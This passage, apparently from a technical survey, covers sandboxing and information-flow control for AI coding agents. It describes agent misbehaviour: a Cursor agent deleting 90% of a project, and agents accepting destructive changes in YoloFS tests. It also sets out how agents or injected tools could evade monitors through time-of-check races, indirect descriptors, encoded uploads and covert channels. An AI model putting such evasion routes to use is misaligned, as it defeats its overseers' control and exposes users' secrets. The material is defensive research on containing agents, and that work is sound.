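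Roy classified only four of the 64 refusals under protected files. Another 28 came from rules that confined the agent to certain places, 26 from rules against destructive commands and five from deliberate tests, and one fitted no category. Four is a minimum, because Roy put each refusal in only one category and considered protected files last. The search also missed refusals by the built-in file tools, and it counted a command again if the agent retried it. None of the refusals interrupted ordinary work on the protected files, but the result would probably differ in a project whose developers edit such files every day.

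The 64 refusals don't measure how well the rules protected files, because a forbidden read that gets through produces no refusal. They do show that the command line is a coarse unit to check, because a permitted program can carry out a forbidden read, and a single command line can combine three permitted steps with a forbidden one.

Users sometimes turn protections off when they get in the way. Zhong and colleagues describe sandboxes that interrupted work with so many requests to rerun a command outside the sandbox that people switched them off. One Cursor user turned off the protection against deleting files so that the agent could remove some duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

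## Does enforcing the path rule in the operating system close the gaps?

A program can open a file only by making a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel opens the file and returns a file descriptor, a number the program then uses to read it. Every program makes the same request, so a rule in the kernel doesn't need the list of program names that kept growing in Roy's deny list.

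On Linux, a program can restrict itself in this way with Landlock, which needs no administrator rights. Salaün (2026) describes the steps in *Landlock*. A harness would typically carry them out in a new process, just before that process runs the agent's command. The process first names the kinds of action to control, such as reading and writing files, and the kernel will refuse all of these by default. It then opens each directory the command needs and adds a rule that grants some of the actions on everything inside. Finally, it gives up the ability to gain extra privileges and applies the rules to itself. Every process it starts later inherits the rules and can add restrictions but not remove them.

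*Locking Down Science Gateways with Landlock and Seccomp* (2025) describes several attempts to escape Landlock from inside with `sudo`, the standard tool for acting as an administrator. All of them failed, as expected, since child processes inherit Landlock's restrictions.

Landlock is awkward for a deny list because its rules only grant access. If one rule grants reading in the billing project's directory, no other rule can exclude `.env`. Instead of granting access to the whole directory, the harness would have to grant it separately to each of the other files and subdirectories. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to base access on permission rather than exclusion, but it replaces a one-line rule with a long list.

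### Refused, masked or never mounted

Landlock blocks commands from opening a forbidden file but doesn't hide the file. Salaün notes that Landlock can't yet restrict the system call that reports a file's size and dates, so a command can still find out that `.env` exists and when it last changed.

Bubblewrap, a small Linux program, can hide files from a command. According to Zhong and colleagues, Claude Code and VS Code Copilot use Bubblewrap, while Codex and Cursor use Landlock. Bubblewrap gives a command its own mount namespace, a private view of the filesystem that starts out empty. It then attaches, or mounts, only the directories the harness specifies, either read-only or writable. If the harness never mounts the user's home directory, the private keys in it have no path inside the sandbox. The billing project's `.env` is harder to leave out because it is in a directory the agent needs,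 but Bubblewrap can mask it by mounting an empty file on top of it.

The choice affects how the agent's programs fail. If the kernel refuses to open `.env`, the tests stop with a permission error, which is easy to diagnose. If the tests find an empty file, they may try to log in with a blank password, and the agent may look for a fault in the login code. If the file is missing, the agent may decide to create one. Leaving a secret unmounted works best when no program in the sandbox expects to find it. Otherwise, a permission error is usually better.

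On macOS, Claude Code and Codex use Seatbelt, Apple's kernel sandbox. A Seatbelt profile is a list of allow and deny rules. Each rule can cover a single file, a directory or all paths that match a regular expression, a text pattern that can replace a glob. Seatbelt can therefore express the owner's deny list almost as written. The kernel checks the profile whenever a sandboxed process opens a file, and child processes inherit the profile.

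### Files that appear after launch

The pattern `**/.env` should also cover files that don't exist yet. During a session, a setup script may fetch a password and write it to a new `.env`, or the programmer may copy one in from another project. Seatbelt can block the new file because it compares the pattern with the path when a process opens the file. Bubblewrap sets up the sandbox's view of the filesystem at launch, so it can mask only the files the harness has found by then. Any file that later appears in a mounted directory is visible inside the sandbox. This is probably why OpenAI's advice on how deep to scan for matching files applies to Linux and Windows but not macOS.

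A masked file can also become visible again. Many editors save a file by writing a new one and renaming it over the old one. If the programmer saves a masked file this way outside the sandbox, current Linux kernels remove the mask along with the old file, and commands in the sandbox can then read the new one.

Whether Landlock blocks a new `.env` depends on how the harness wrote the rules. If the harness granted access to the whole project directory, commands can read the new file. If it granted access to existing files one by one to leave out `.env`, the kernel blocks the new `.env`, but it also blocks every new source file and compiled module, so the build fails.

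The owner can avoid the problem by keeping all the passwords in one directory outside the project, instead of relying on a pattern. If the harness never mounts that directory or grants access to it, any new file there has the same protection from the start. The tests then need another way to get their password.

### One file, several names

Linux stores a file's name separately from the file. An inode is the filesystem's record of a file, including its owner, its permissions and where its data is. A directory is a list that connects names to inodes. Two names for the same inode are called hard links, and they have equal status. A bind mount makes a directory available at a second path. Renaming a file changes its directory entry but not its inode.

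A rule that only compares path text protects a file under just one name, so an agent that can create links could give a forbidden file a second name in a directory it may read. The Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock LSM* explains that Landlock ties access rights to the inode, so a rule on a directory still applies when a process reaches it through a bind mount. Landlock also refuses any link or rename that would give a file more access rights in its new directory than it had in the old one. However, many containers use overlay filesystems to merge several directories into one. Salaün warns that Landlock treats the merged directory as separate from the originals, so restricting an original doesn't restrict the same file in the merged directory.

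Linux developers argued for years about whether a security rule should refer to a path or to the object at that path. AppArmor and SELinux, two kernel systems for confining programs, use different approaches. AppArmor identifies a file by its path, and its rules can contain path patterns. SELinux stores a label with the file's inode, and its rules refer to labels.

SELinux's supporters argued that a path isn't a property of the file. Anyone who can link, rename or mount a file can change its path, and so change which rule applies, but its SELinux label stays with the inode. A policy written in labels also lets an analyst work out which programs could pass data to which others without knowing where every file is.

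AppArmor's supporters replied that administrators think in paths. They can read and correct a short list of paths, whereas they often switch off a policy they don't understand. AppArmor also limits the links a program may create, which answers part of the renaming objection. Labels can be lost when a program replaces a file, because the replacement has a new inode and normally takes its label from the directory. A specially labelled `.env` can therefore lose its protection when an editor saves it, whereas AppArmor's rule still applies because the name is the same.

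Both sides are right, but about different changes. A label still applies after a file is moved or renamed, while a path rule still applies when a program replaces the file with a new inode at the same path. Programs often recreate `.env` under the same name, so a path rule suits it. The files in `vendor/tariff/` rarely change but might move, so labels suit them better. Neither system handles copying well, because a copy has a new path and a new inode, and SELinux normally labels it according to the directory it is in, not the file it came from.

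### A rule for each program

Labels allow a rule that a path pattern can't express: the compiler may read a file, but the agent may not. Boebert and Kain proposed this approach, called type enforcement, in 1985. As Roy describes it, each running program belongs to a domain, each file has a type, and a table states what every domain may do to every type. The system refuses anything the table leaves out. A table for the billing project might look like this:

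| Domain | Ordinary source | `vendor/tariff/` | `.env` | Compiled program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's shell | Read, write | Nothing | Nothing | Read |
| Compiler | Read | Read | Nothing | Read, write |
| Test runner | Read | Nothing | Read | Read, run |

SELinux implements type enforcement and can move a process into a new domain when it runs a particular program. The agent's shell can't open `vendor/tariff/`, but when it starts the compiler, the new process enters the compiler's domain and can open it. An auditor can check all twelve cells in a minute, but Roy's deny list is too long to check that quickly.

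This is much closer to what the owner wants than a list of paths, but an administrator has to load the policy into the kernel. The agent also still chooses when to start the compiler and which options to give it. If it selects a mode that prints the source, the table permits every file access involved. Roy argues that a process shouldn't be able to gain access to a file by starting a program that is allowed to read it, and found no system that met this requirement.

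### What went wrong with earlier sandboxes

A check close to the kernel can still fail. In *Traps and Pitfalls*, Garfinkel (2003) described the mistakes his group made while building Janus, a sandbox that intercepted system calls. When a program tried to open a file, a kernel module paused the program and passed the request to a separate monitor, which allowed or denied it according to the policy.

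Some of the mistakes came from duplicating information the kernel already had. Janus recorded the type of each network connection when a program created it. But a program can reassign the number that identifies a connection, which made the record wrong and meant Janus could allow something the policy forbade. Experienced Unix programmers wrote this code, and nobody noticed the fault until a rewrite several years later. Janus also tried to work out for itself which file a path led to, and sometimes got it wrong because the answer can differ from one process to another. In both cases the solution was to get the information from the kernel. A harness that works out file names from a command line has the same problem and less information, because the command hasn't started yet.

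Other mistakes involved indirect access to files. A program that can't open a file may receive an open descriptor for it from another process, or get the contents from a helper. Garfinkel gives the example of a system service that looks up user accounts for other programs. A sandboxed program that can contact the service may learn things it couldn't read directly. Hooks and MCP servers create the same risk for a coding agent.

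Janus was also open to races between the check and the use. The monitor reads a path from the program's memory and approves it, but another thread of the program can replace the path before the kernel reads it again to carry out the request. Watson (2007), in *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers*, tested such attacks on GSWTK, Systrace and CerbNG and got past protections in all three. Watson also examined 23 of GSWTK's wrappers, which are pieces of code that run before and after a system call, and found at least one of these flaws in 16 of them.

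Moving the check into the kernel isn't enough by itself. GSWTK ran entirely inside the kernel, but its wrapper and the kernel each made their own copy of the path, and the attack changed the original between the two copies. Landlock avoids this race by checking the file the kernel has already found, not the text the program supplied. It therefore doesn't need to copy the path again, resolve it with its own code or keep a separate record of what the process has open. AppArmor also checks the file the kernel has found, even though its rules are written as paths.

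An agent may still reach denied files indirectly under Landlock. The kernel checks Landlock's read permission when a process opens a file but not each time it reads from it, so a descriptor that a process opened before entering the sandbox still works. Landlock can stop a sandboxed process from contacting processes outside the sandbox through one kind of local socket, but Salaün lists no equivalent for sockets that have a name in the filesystem. The owner therefore still has to decide which helper processes the agent may contact.

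Some decisions can't be made in advance, such as whether to allow a connection to an address the program looks up while running. Wang and Zheng (2026) present *Sandlock*, a Linux sandbox that leaves fixed path rules to Landlock and sends only such decisions to a supervisor outside the kernel. The supervisor copies the address once, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself, so changing the original has no effect. Sandlock starts a command in about 6 milliseconds, compared with about 300 for Docker without administrator rights, which matters for an agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute. Sandlock won't start if the kernel's version of Landlock is too old, whereas a program that follows Salaün's advice to use whatever protection is available may run with less protection than its owner expects.

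### What the kernel still can't decide

If the owner put the harness, its hooks and its MCP servers in one kernel sandbox that blocked `vendor/tariff/` with no exceptions, this would close fourteen of the fifteen routes in Roy's table, leaving only the version-control history. This is strong protection for a secret that no program in the sandbox needs, such as a personal private key. But the billing project wouldn't build without access to that directory, and an exception for the compiler or the whole build would reopen the routes that run through it.

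A kernel rule on the original file's path also doesn't cover files derived from the original, such as a search index or a backup. The owner can block only the derived files they know about.

The owner must also set a boundary that allows the work while protecting the data, before knowing what the agent will need. Zhong and colleagues point out that widening the boundary with Landlock or Bubblewrap requires restarting the command.

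Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, measured the effects of too narrow a boundary. They gave an agent 85 programming tasks and a fixed profile that allowed access to system programs, libraries and similar resources. None of their 340 attacks succeeded, but the agent solved only 8% of the tasks, compared with 71% without restrictions. The profile blocked writing to the project, which any practical sandbox for programming would allow, so the result exaggerates how much a fixed boundary reduces the number of tasks solved. However, allowing those writes would also have let a malicious script change the project's files.

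### Letting the user decide during the task

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that runs on top of the existing one and lets the user change the boundary while the agent works. They call this progressive permission. Each agent command runs with YoloFS as its entire filesystem, so every file access passes through it. When a command tries to open a file whose rule is "ask", YoloFS pauses the command and shows the user the path, the operation and the process name. The user can allow or refuse that one access or save a rule for later ones. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS refuses. The agent can't answer the prompt or change the rules.

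YoloFS treats changes to files differently, because it can undo them. It stages each change, keeping it apart from the real files until the user accepts it. After each command, it takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try again.

The researchers tested this on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code avoided the damage in only one task, where it inspected the program and asked the user before running it. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in 8 of the 11. In the other three, including one where a setup script overwrote `.env` with default values, it accepted the changes as part of the task. These changes were still staged, so the user could have rejected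 them.

The result is encouraging, but the projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and an unexpected deletion is easy to spot in such a short list of changes. In a separate speed test based on work on the Linux kernel, YoloFS had more than 100,000 files to commit. An agent or a user could easily miss one bad change among so many.

The team also ran 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as reading, moving or searching for a file. Claude Code succeeded in 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it, and the average number of prompts fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Codex also averaged 0.4. The test program approved every request and chose not to be asked again where it could, so the prompt counts measure how often users would have to answer but not whether they would answer well.

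None of the 11 destructive tasks tested whether YoloFS could keep a secret from the agent. Staging can't do this because it can't undo a read. The permission prompt can, but a saved rule applies to a path, not a program. If the owner sees the compiler's name in a prompt and permanently allows it to read `vendor/tariff/`, every other command the agent runs can read the directory too.

### Letting a model decide

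AgentBouncer, which Joos and Pradel presented in November 2026, uses a second language model instead of the user to decide on access requests that its rules and earlier decisions don't settle. It intercepts requests with seccomp, a Linux feature that can pause a system call and pass it to another process for a decision. A list of 60 allow rules and a store of earlier decisions settle most requests. For the rest, the second model, called the arbiter, receives the user's task, the current tool call, the agent's explanation for it and the requested access. The arbiter assesses whether the access is necessary and whether it is safe, and refuses anything unsafe. The less necessary an access seems, the more certain its safety must be. In runs without an attack, AgentBouncer made about 28,000 decisions per task, about eight of which needed the arbiter.

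The 340 attacks combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of introducing them: a prompt injection, a malicious tool, a planted script and a poisoned project. AgentBouncer reduced their success rate from 99% to 11%. The agent solved 73% of its tasks when there was no attack, about the same as without protection, but the average time rose from 60 to 108 seconds.

In one attack, a tool checked a code change as advertised but also tried to delete a system file. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion and let the check finish. For comparison, fixed rules based only on the tool call let 89% of the malicious-tool attacks through and blocked about a quarter of the harmless calls when there was no attack. AgentSentinel, a monitor that stops a process after it detects something harmful, let 34% of all the attacks succeed. In 24 of them, the full damage happened even though AgentSentinel stopped the process.

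Most of the attacks that got past AgentBouncer did something that wasn't clearly harmful on its own, such as reading a possibly sensitive file without sending it anywhere. Joos and Pradel trust the model provider and allow the agent to read secrets, as long as the secrets don't reach untrusted outsiders. This policy fits the owner's aims for `customers.csv` but not for `vendor/tariff/`.

Watson's race may also apply to AgentBouncer. Wang and Zheng point out that when a supervisor tells seccomp to let a system call continue, the kernel reads the path from the program's memory again. A hostile program could change the path after the arbiter approves it, unless AgentBouncer takes precautions like those in Sandlock. AgentBouncer's evaluation used attacks adapted from a collection of risky code, and none of the attacks Joos and Pradel describe tries to change the path after approval.

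The arbiter also has to judge each request without a record of what the program has read. In one attack, a script read a configuration file and tried to send it to an outside server. The arbiter allowed the read in three of the four versions but blocked the upload in all of them, because it could see the file's contents in the request. If the script had encoded the contents first, the arbiter would have seen only the address and unreadable data, with nothing to connect them to the file.

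## What does information-flow control track that a path rule cannot?

A label is a tag on data that records who may read it (confidentiality) or how far to trust its origin (integrity). Information-flow control copies these labels from a program's inputs to its outputs. Encoding a secret file in a script before uploading it therefore doesn't bypass the control, because the encoded text has the same label as the file.

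*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three commands. An agent may read `servers.csv`, a company's inventory, to run checks on the local machine. It may also upload status reports to an outside site, but the inventory must never go there. The agent first uploads a harmless file, `report.txt`. It then copies the inventory into the report and uploads the report again.

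Both uploads use the same command, path and destination. A path rule checks nothing else, so it must either block both uploads or allow both and let the inventory leave the machine. Better patterns don't help, because the uploads differ only in what happened between them.

Labels track how data moves between files. The inventory starts as Sensitive and the report as Public, and copying the inventory into the report makes the report Sensitive too. A rule that allows uploads of public data only will accept the report before the copy and refuse it afterward. The rule will also refuse the report if the agent copies the inventory through a temporary file, but it will still let the agent upload a different report made from a public template.

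### The case for forbidding the copy

A path rule that stopped the agent from reading the inventory would make both uploads harmless, because nothing from the inventory could reach the report. But denying reads doesn't work for the inventory, which the user wants the agent to check, or for `customers.csv` in the billing project. It does work for a file the agent can do without, such as a private key, as long as the system checks every read, and in that case labels would add only complexity.

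The path rule could also keep a record of what the program has read. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes a two-state monitor that forbids a program to send anything once it has read a file. If the monitor watched only for reads of `servers.csv`, it would get all three commands right. But it would refuse every later upload, including reports unrelated to the inventory. It would also need to keep its state after the session ends, because `report.txt` stays on the disk and a new session could upload it. A label on the file avoids both problems.

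Lists of network addresses have a similar limit. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) points out that fetching a public web address is normally harmless, but can leak confidential data if the address contains it. A fixed list can prevent this leak only by blocking the site, which also blocks harmless requests.

The problem is older than agents. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) gives an example in which Tom lets Dick read a file called PRIVATE but doesn't want Harry to see it. Dick can copy it to a new file that he owns and let Harry read the copy. Even if Dick is honest, he may use a text editor that Harry wrote, and the editor can make the copy without his knowledge. Like Harry's editor, an agent that has read a prompt injection can copy private data for someone else without its user's knowledge.

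### How labels combine

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) set out the structure that most later systems use. In today's notation, A ⊑ B means that data labelled A may flow into anything labelled B. The join, A ⊔ B, is the label of anything computed from data labelled A and data labelled B.

Denning derived the properties of the order from what programs do. Copying a variable to itself is harmless, so A ⊑ A. A program that copies *a* into *b* and then *b* into *c* has copied *a* into *c*, so if A ⊑ B and B ⊑ C, then A ⊑ C. If data may flow in both directions between two labels, one is redundant. Because the order is transitive, a system can check each step separately, and if it allows every step, the whole sequence is safe, however many copies the agent makes.

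The join A ⊔ B must be at least as strict as both A and B. Otherwise, a program that may not copy *a* into *c* could put *a* + *b* there instead, with *b* set to zero. But the join should be no stricter than necessary, so if A and B may each flow to C, then A ⊔ B may too. If the set of labels is finite and has a lowest label for public data, these requirements make it a lattice, in which any two labels have a unique join.

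For confidentiality, a label can be the set of people who may read the data. A smaller set is stricter, and the join is the intersection, because only someone who may read both sources may read the result. In the billing project, the company and the model provider may read `customers.csv`, while the company and the firm that licenses the code may read `vendor/tariff/`. Suppose a script writes a test file that contains some customer rows and some constants from the licensed code. Its label is

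{company, provider} ⊔ {company, licensor} = {company, provider} ∩ {company, licensor} = {company}

Neither the provider nor the licensor may read the test file, although each could have read part of it. A sink also has a set of readers, and data may go there only if the data's label includes all of them. The company and the provider can read a hosted model's context, so the customer rows may enter it, but the licensed code and the test file may not. The same check stops all three from going to a stranger's web server.

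For integrity, the simplest lattice has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), with T ⊑ U. Trusted data may flow anywhere, but untrusted data may flow only to places labeled untrusted. If the agent combines trusted customer rows with prices from a web page, the result's label is the join of the two, T ⊔ U = U, so the agent may not write it back to the trusted table. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also describes a finer version, in which the label is the set of people who may have written the data. The join is then the union of the sets, because anyone in either set could have influenced the result.

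A full label pairs a confidentiality label with an integrity label, and the system compares and joins each part separately. The number of possible labels grows quickly, but people tend to use few of them. Sandhu cites a lattice based on military practice that used only 21 of its 1,024 possible labels.

### Rules for reading and writing

An operating system can monitor which files a program reads and writes, but not what the program does with the data in between. A cautious system therefore treats anything the program writes as if it may contain anything the program has read. To do this, it gives each process a label P. The process may read a file labelled A only if A ⊑ P, and may write to a file labelled B only if P ⊑ B. If it does both, then A ⊑ P ⊑ B, so the order permits the flow from A to B.

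Applied to confidentiality, these are the rules of the Bell-LaPadula model, developed for military systems in the 1970s. A process may not read data above its own level or write data below it. Suppose that PRIVATE is secret, Tom and Dick have secret clearance, and Harry doesn't. If Dick runs Harry's editor at the secret level, it can read the file, but any copy it makes is also secret. If he runs it at the unclassified level, it can't read the file. Harry can't get the contents in either case, but the rules wouldn't stop him if he also had secret clearance. The rules restrict programs more tightly than people. Dick is trusted to write an unclassified memo without putting secrets in it, but he must log in at the unclassified level to do so.

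Bell-LaPadula lets data flow upwards, so an unclassified process can write to a secret file and corrupt it, even though it can't read it. Biba addressed this with equivalent rules for integrity, under which a process may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to anything more trustworthy. These rules look like the reverse of Bell-LaPadula's because Biba put high integrity at the top of the lattice. Sandhu shows that this is only a difference in notation, since turning the integrity lattice upside down, so that T ⊑ U, gives the same two rules as Bell-LaPadula. In the billing project, Biba's rules would stop any process that had read a web page from changing `customers.csv`.

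A fixed process label doesn't suit an agent well. A process labelled Sensitive can read the inventory but can never upload a report, while one labelled Public can upload the report but can never read the inventory. Some systems therefore let the label rise as the process reads. The agent starts as Public, uploads its report, and becomes Sensitive when it opens the inventory. ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system from the 1960s, raised a process's label in this way as it opened files. But Denning found a serious flaw in its published design, which let a process with top-secret clearance write anything it had already read to an existing unclassified file.

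### What "no flow" means

The Purdue University lecture slides *Non-interference and Non-deducibility* point out that Bell-LaPadula describes mechanisms for preventing illegal flows but doesn't define the absence of such flows. Goguen and Meseguer supplied a definition in 1982, which they called noninterference. SRI, the institute where researchers developed the theory, explains that one part of a system doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first does can influence what the second later sees.

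For a deterministic system, let *w* be the sequence of everybody's inputs and purge(*w*) the same sequence without the inputs from secret users. Let out(*w*) be what a public user sees. Noninterference requires that

out(*w*) = out(purge(*w*)) for every *w*

The definition therefore compares two runs. For stored data, the equivalent test runs a program twice with the same public inputs but different secrets. If the public outputs differ, the program has leaked information about the secret.

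A program can fail this test without copying any secret data. In an example adapted from Denning, *a* is a secret bit and *b* is a public variable that starts as 1. The program's only line sets *b* to 0 if *a* is 0. Afterwards *b* equals *a*, even though the program can only write a constant. When *a* is 1, it writes nothing, and *b* still reveals the secret. Denning called this an implicit flow, because the information passes through which branch the program takes.

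Fenton, another 1970s researcher, proposed raising the process's label whenever it entered a branch that depended on a secret, so that anything it wrote there would become secret too. This catches the write when *a* is 0, but there is no write when *a* is 1. Fenton also devised a short program that leaks a secret despite this rule. Two variables, *b* and *c*, start as false with public labels. The program sets *c* to true if *a* is false, then sets *b* to true if *c* is false.

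| | If *a* is true | If *a* is false |
|---|---|---|
| After the first step | *c* is false and public | *c* is true and secret |
| After the second step | *b* is true and public | *b* is false and public |

In both cases, *b* ends up equal to *a* and has a public label. The label on *c* is wrong when *a* is true, because *c* then reveals that the program skipped the first assignment. To correct that label, the monitor would have to know what the program would have done if *a* had been false.

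A compiler can detect this because it can examine both branches. Denning proposed that the compiler add an instruction that raises the label on *c* whether or not the assignment happens. In *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, Denning and Denning went further and checked the whole program before it ran. Both methods need the program's source code and labels for its variables. A coding agent's command may start many programs that the harness has only in compiled form, so the harness usually has to monitor them as they run.

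### Why a monitor has to be too strict

McLean (1994) proved in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* that watching single runs can't determine whether a system leaks secrets. A system that can produce every possible combination of secret inputs and public outputs leaks nothing, because any public output could have occurred with any secret. If we remove all the runs except those in which the public output repeats the previous secret input, the smaller system leaks everything, yet each of its runs was also a run of the first system. A test that looks at one run at a time and accepts every run of the safe system must therefore accept every run of the leaky one.

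Schneider concluded that a monitor that watches a program and stops it before it breaks a rule can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violations show up at a definite point in a single run. "Only Tom may read this file" and "send nothing after reading this file" are safety properties, but noninterference isn't. A monitor can still prevent every forbidden flow by enforcing a stricter rule that implies noninterference, but it then also stops some harmless runs or, in the extreme case, every run.

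Costa and colleagues argue that full noninterference for an agent would essentially mean forbidding any tool call that might write public data after any call that might have read secret data. They settle for a weaker guarantee, explicit secrecy, which stops a program from copying secret data to a public place but not from revealing something about that data through its choice of actions. For example, an agent that has read a secret could fetch one of two harmless web pages depending on one bit of the secret.

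This seems a reasonable compromise against mistakes, because an agent is unlikely to encode a password in its choice of web pages by accident. It is riskier against an attacker who controls the agent's tool calls. The attacker could leak a 128-bit key through 128 choices between two pages, or through fewer choices among more pages, and a session may contain hundreds of tool calls.

The covert channels that Lampson warned about can use any resource that programs share. Sandhu describes a secret process that takes up most of the machine's memory to send a 1 and releases it to send a 0. An unclassified process then asks for a lot of memory and learns the bit from whether the request succeeds. Other programs add noise, but the two processes can correct for errors. Sandhu reports rates of up to several million bits per second on systems that do nothing about the problem.

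The protection mechanism can itself leak information. Denning describes a program that leaks a secret number by attempting that many forbidden operations, which the program's owner then counts in the log. A coding agent's refused tool calls could leak a secret in the same way if an outsider can see the log. Changing a label can also reveal something, because a file that becomes secret disappears from public users' view. Lattice models aren't designed to cover leaks through memory use or timing, so system designers have to limit those channels separately, for example by restricting how much the agent's programs share with others.

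### Releasing data deliberately

Joins only make labels stricter, so strict information-flow control would prevent many ordinary tasks. In the billing project, the outcome of a test that logs in to the database depends on the password, so "test passed" has the password's label. A summary of why customers leave has the label of `customers.csv`, even if it names nobody and the owner wants to publish it. Releasing such results requires declassification, a deliberate and authorised relaxation of a confidentiality label. The equivalent for integrity is endorsement, in which somebody might check a price from a web page and mark it as trusted.

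Sandhu gives the example of a sanitizer, a process that removes the sensitive parts of a document. Data may flow from secret to the sanitizer and from the sanitizer to public, but not directly from secret to public. This breaks the transitivity that Denning's lattice requires, so systems usually treat the sanitizer as an exception. Type enforcement, which uses a table of which programs may access which files, can express these flows directly. In either case, security depends on the sanitizer removing enough, which cannot be determined from any label.

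An attacker who can't read a secret may still be able to get someone else to declassify it. Robust declassification requires that an attacker have no influence over the decision to release data. For agents, Costa and colleagues and Kim, Trampert and colleagues build it from two checks on an outgoing tool call. The first passes if only trusted data influenced the call, and the second passes if every recipient is allowed to read the data. Robust declassification requires the call to pass at least one check, while a stricter policy requires both.

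| What influenced the call | May every recipient read the data? | Robust declassification | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted data only | Yes | Allow | Allow |
| Trusted data only | No | Allow as a deliberate release | Refuse |
| Some untrusted data | Yes | Allow | Refuse |
| Some untrusted data | No | Refuse | Refuse |

Under robust declassification, the billing agent could send customer data to an outside analyst at the user's request, but not after a web page had influenced the agent. This defends well against prompt injection but poorly against the model's own errors, because it treats any release in a trusted context as intentional. The weakness is serious because model errors lay behind many of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. For `customers.csv`, it would be safer to require both checks and let the user approve exceptions.

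### When everything becomes secret

Over-tainting is the spread of restrictive labels to data that the secret or untrusted input did not influence. It happens because a monitor that tracks only system calls cannot detect what a script does with the data it reads. If a script reads one file and writes another, the monitor must treat the second file as containing data from the first, even if the script wrote only the date. Searching a whole disk is worse, because the search program opens every file. The agent's label then rises to the strictest label among those files, even if the search finds no matches. Such searches caused some of the false alarms in Sistla and colleagues' tests of Tether.

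Over a long session, these labels accumulate. Once the agent's label is Sensitive, every file it writes becomes Sensitive, and so does any process that reads one of those files. The system eventually refuses nearly all uploads, much as Schneider's two-state monitor does after the first read. Users then grow tired of approval requests, or they declassify everything.

Designers can slow the spread by labelling smaller units. A single label for a whole session needs little bookkeeping but rises quickly, whereas separate labels for each process and file let unrelated work continue. Some early systems also lowered a file's label when a program replaced its contents with less sensitive data. But lowering labels is risky if the monitor has missed an implicit flow, because a variable labelled public can still hold a secret, as Fenton's program shows.

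### Four operating systems that used labels

Between 2000 and 2007, researchers built several systems that applied these ideas to ordinary processes and files. Fraser's LOMAC (2000), an addition to the Linux kernel, protected only integrity. Processes started at the higher of two levels and dropped to the lower one when they read low-level data, such as anything from the network. They could then no longer change high-level files. LOMAC needed almost no configuration, partly because it assigned levels to files by path.

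Efstathopoulos and colleagues' Asbestos (2005) was a new operating system in which any program could create its own labels and decide who might declassify them. This suits a web server with thousands of customers, since no administrator could define a label for each. The kernel checked labels when one process sent a message to another, and raised the receiver's label automatically. Zeldovich and colleagues' HiStar (2006) instead required a process to request any change to its own label. An automatic change can leak information in the way Denning described, because others may be able to detect it. Krohn and colleagues' Flume (2007) brought similar controls to Linux through a separate monitor that made system calls for the processes it confined.

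| System | What has a label | When it checks | Main practical obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOMAC | Processes and files | On reads and writes | A process can lose write access partway through its work |
| Asbestos | Processes and their communication ports | When a process sends a message | Needs a new operating system and programs written for it |
| HiStar | Every kernel object, including threads and memory | On every operation on an object | Needs a new operating system |
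| Flume | Processes and files | When a process communicates or opens a file | Slower system calls and changes to applications |

None of the four became a common way to protect a programmer's machine. To use Asbestos or HiStar, people had to give up an operating system that already ran their software. Flume avoided this, but its security depended on the whole Linux kernel, and a wiki ran 34% to 43% slower after the researchers adapted it to Flume.

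Labels also make failures hard to diagnose. Asbestos discarded forbidden messages without telling the sender, because an error message could have leaked information. Someone must also choose the labels and decide who may remove them, which can take longer than building the mechanism. Sistla and colleagues note that the security community took about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux.

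One of HiStar's demonstrations is close to what the billing project needs. A virus scanner has to read all of a user's private files but shouldn't send them anywhere, so HiStar let it read them but kept it off the network, and a small trusted program passed on its results. The owner could run the compiler the same way. If the agent then chose a printing mode, which type enforcement would permit, the printed text would have the label of `vendor/tariff/` and couldn't enter a hosted model's context. But a genuine error message would have that label too, so the agent couldn't read it until a trusted program had decided how much of the quoted line to release.

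## How can labels follow data through shell commands and files?

A coding agent runs ordinary Linux programs that don't handle labels, and its harness can't determine from a command line which files those programs will open. Three systems from 2026 deal with this by monitoring each command as it runs. Flowsh, from Kim and colleagues, replaces the agent's shell tool. Tether, from Sistla and colleagues, uses a command's system calls to work out what the command did with each file. ActPlane, from Zheng, Wu and colleagues, keeps the labels in the kernel.

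### One command in Flowsh

When the agent calls the shell tool, the harness passes Flowsh the command and the context's current label. Flowsh starts a new Bubblewrap sandbox for the command. Programs inside it have no direct network connection and can't contact other programs on the machine. Data can reach them only through the filesystem or through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards network traffic, and Flowsh monitors both.

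For files, it uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel. The monitor records the inode number of each file that a process opens for reading, runs, or receives as an open descriptor from another process. It therefore identifies the same file whether the command used its usual path, a symbolic link or a hard link, or didn't name the file at all. Opening a file counts as reading all of it. Listing a directory counts as reading the file names in it, which have their own label.

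The monitor can record file opens faster than Flowsh processes them, so Flowsh pauses the command when the record buffer is three-quarters full. If a record is lost anyway, Flowsh gives the command the strictest possible label, as if it had read every file, so the failure leads to unnecessary refusals rather than a leak.

The proxy identifies each address the command contacts, and Flowsh adds that address's label before the command receives any data from it. Each address has one label, so everything on GitHub has the same label, no matter who posted it.

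Flowsh joins all these labels into one for the whole command *c*, including every program it starts:

ℓ(*c*) = ℓ(context) ⊔ ℓ(arguments) ⊔ ℓ(files opened) ⊔ ℓ(addresses contacted)

The arguments have a separate label only when the harness fills in a variable whose contents the main model hasn't seen. The formula includes the context label because anything in the model's context may have influenced the command it wrote.

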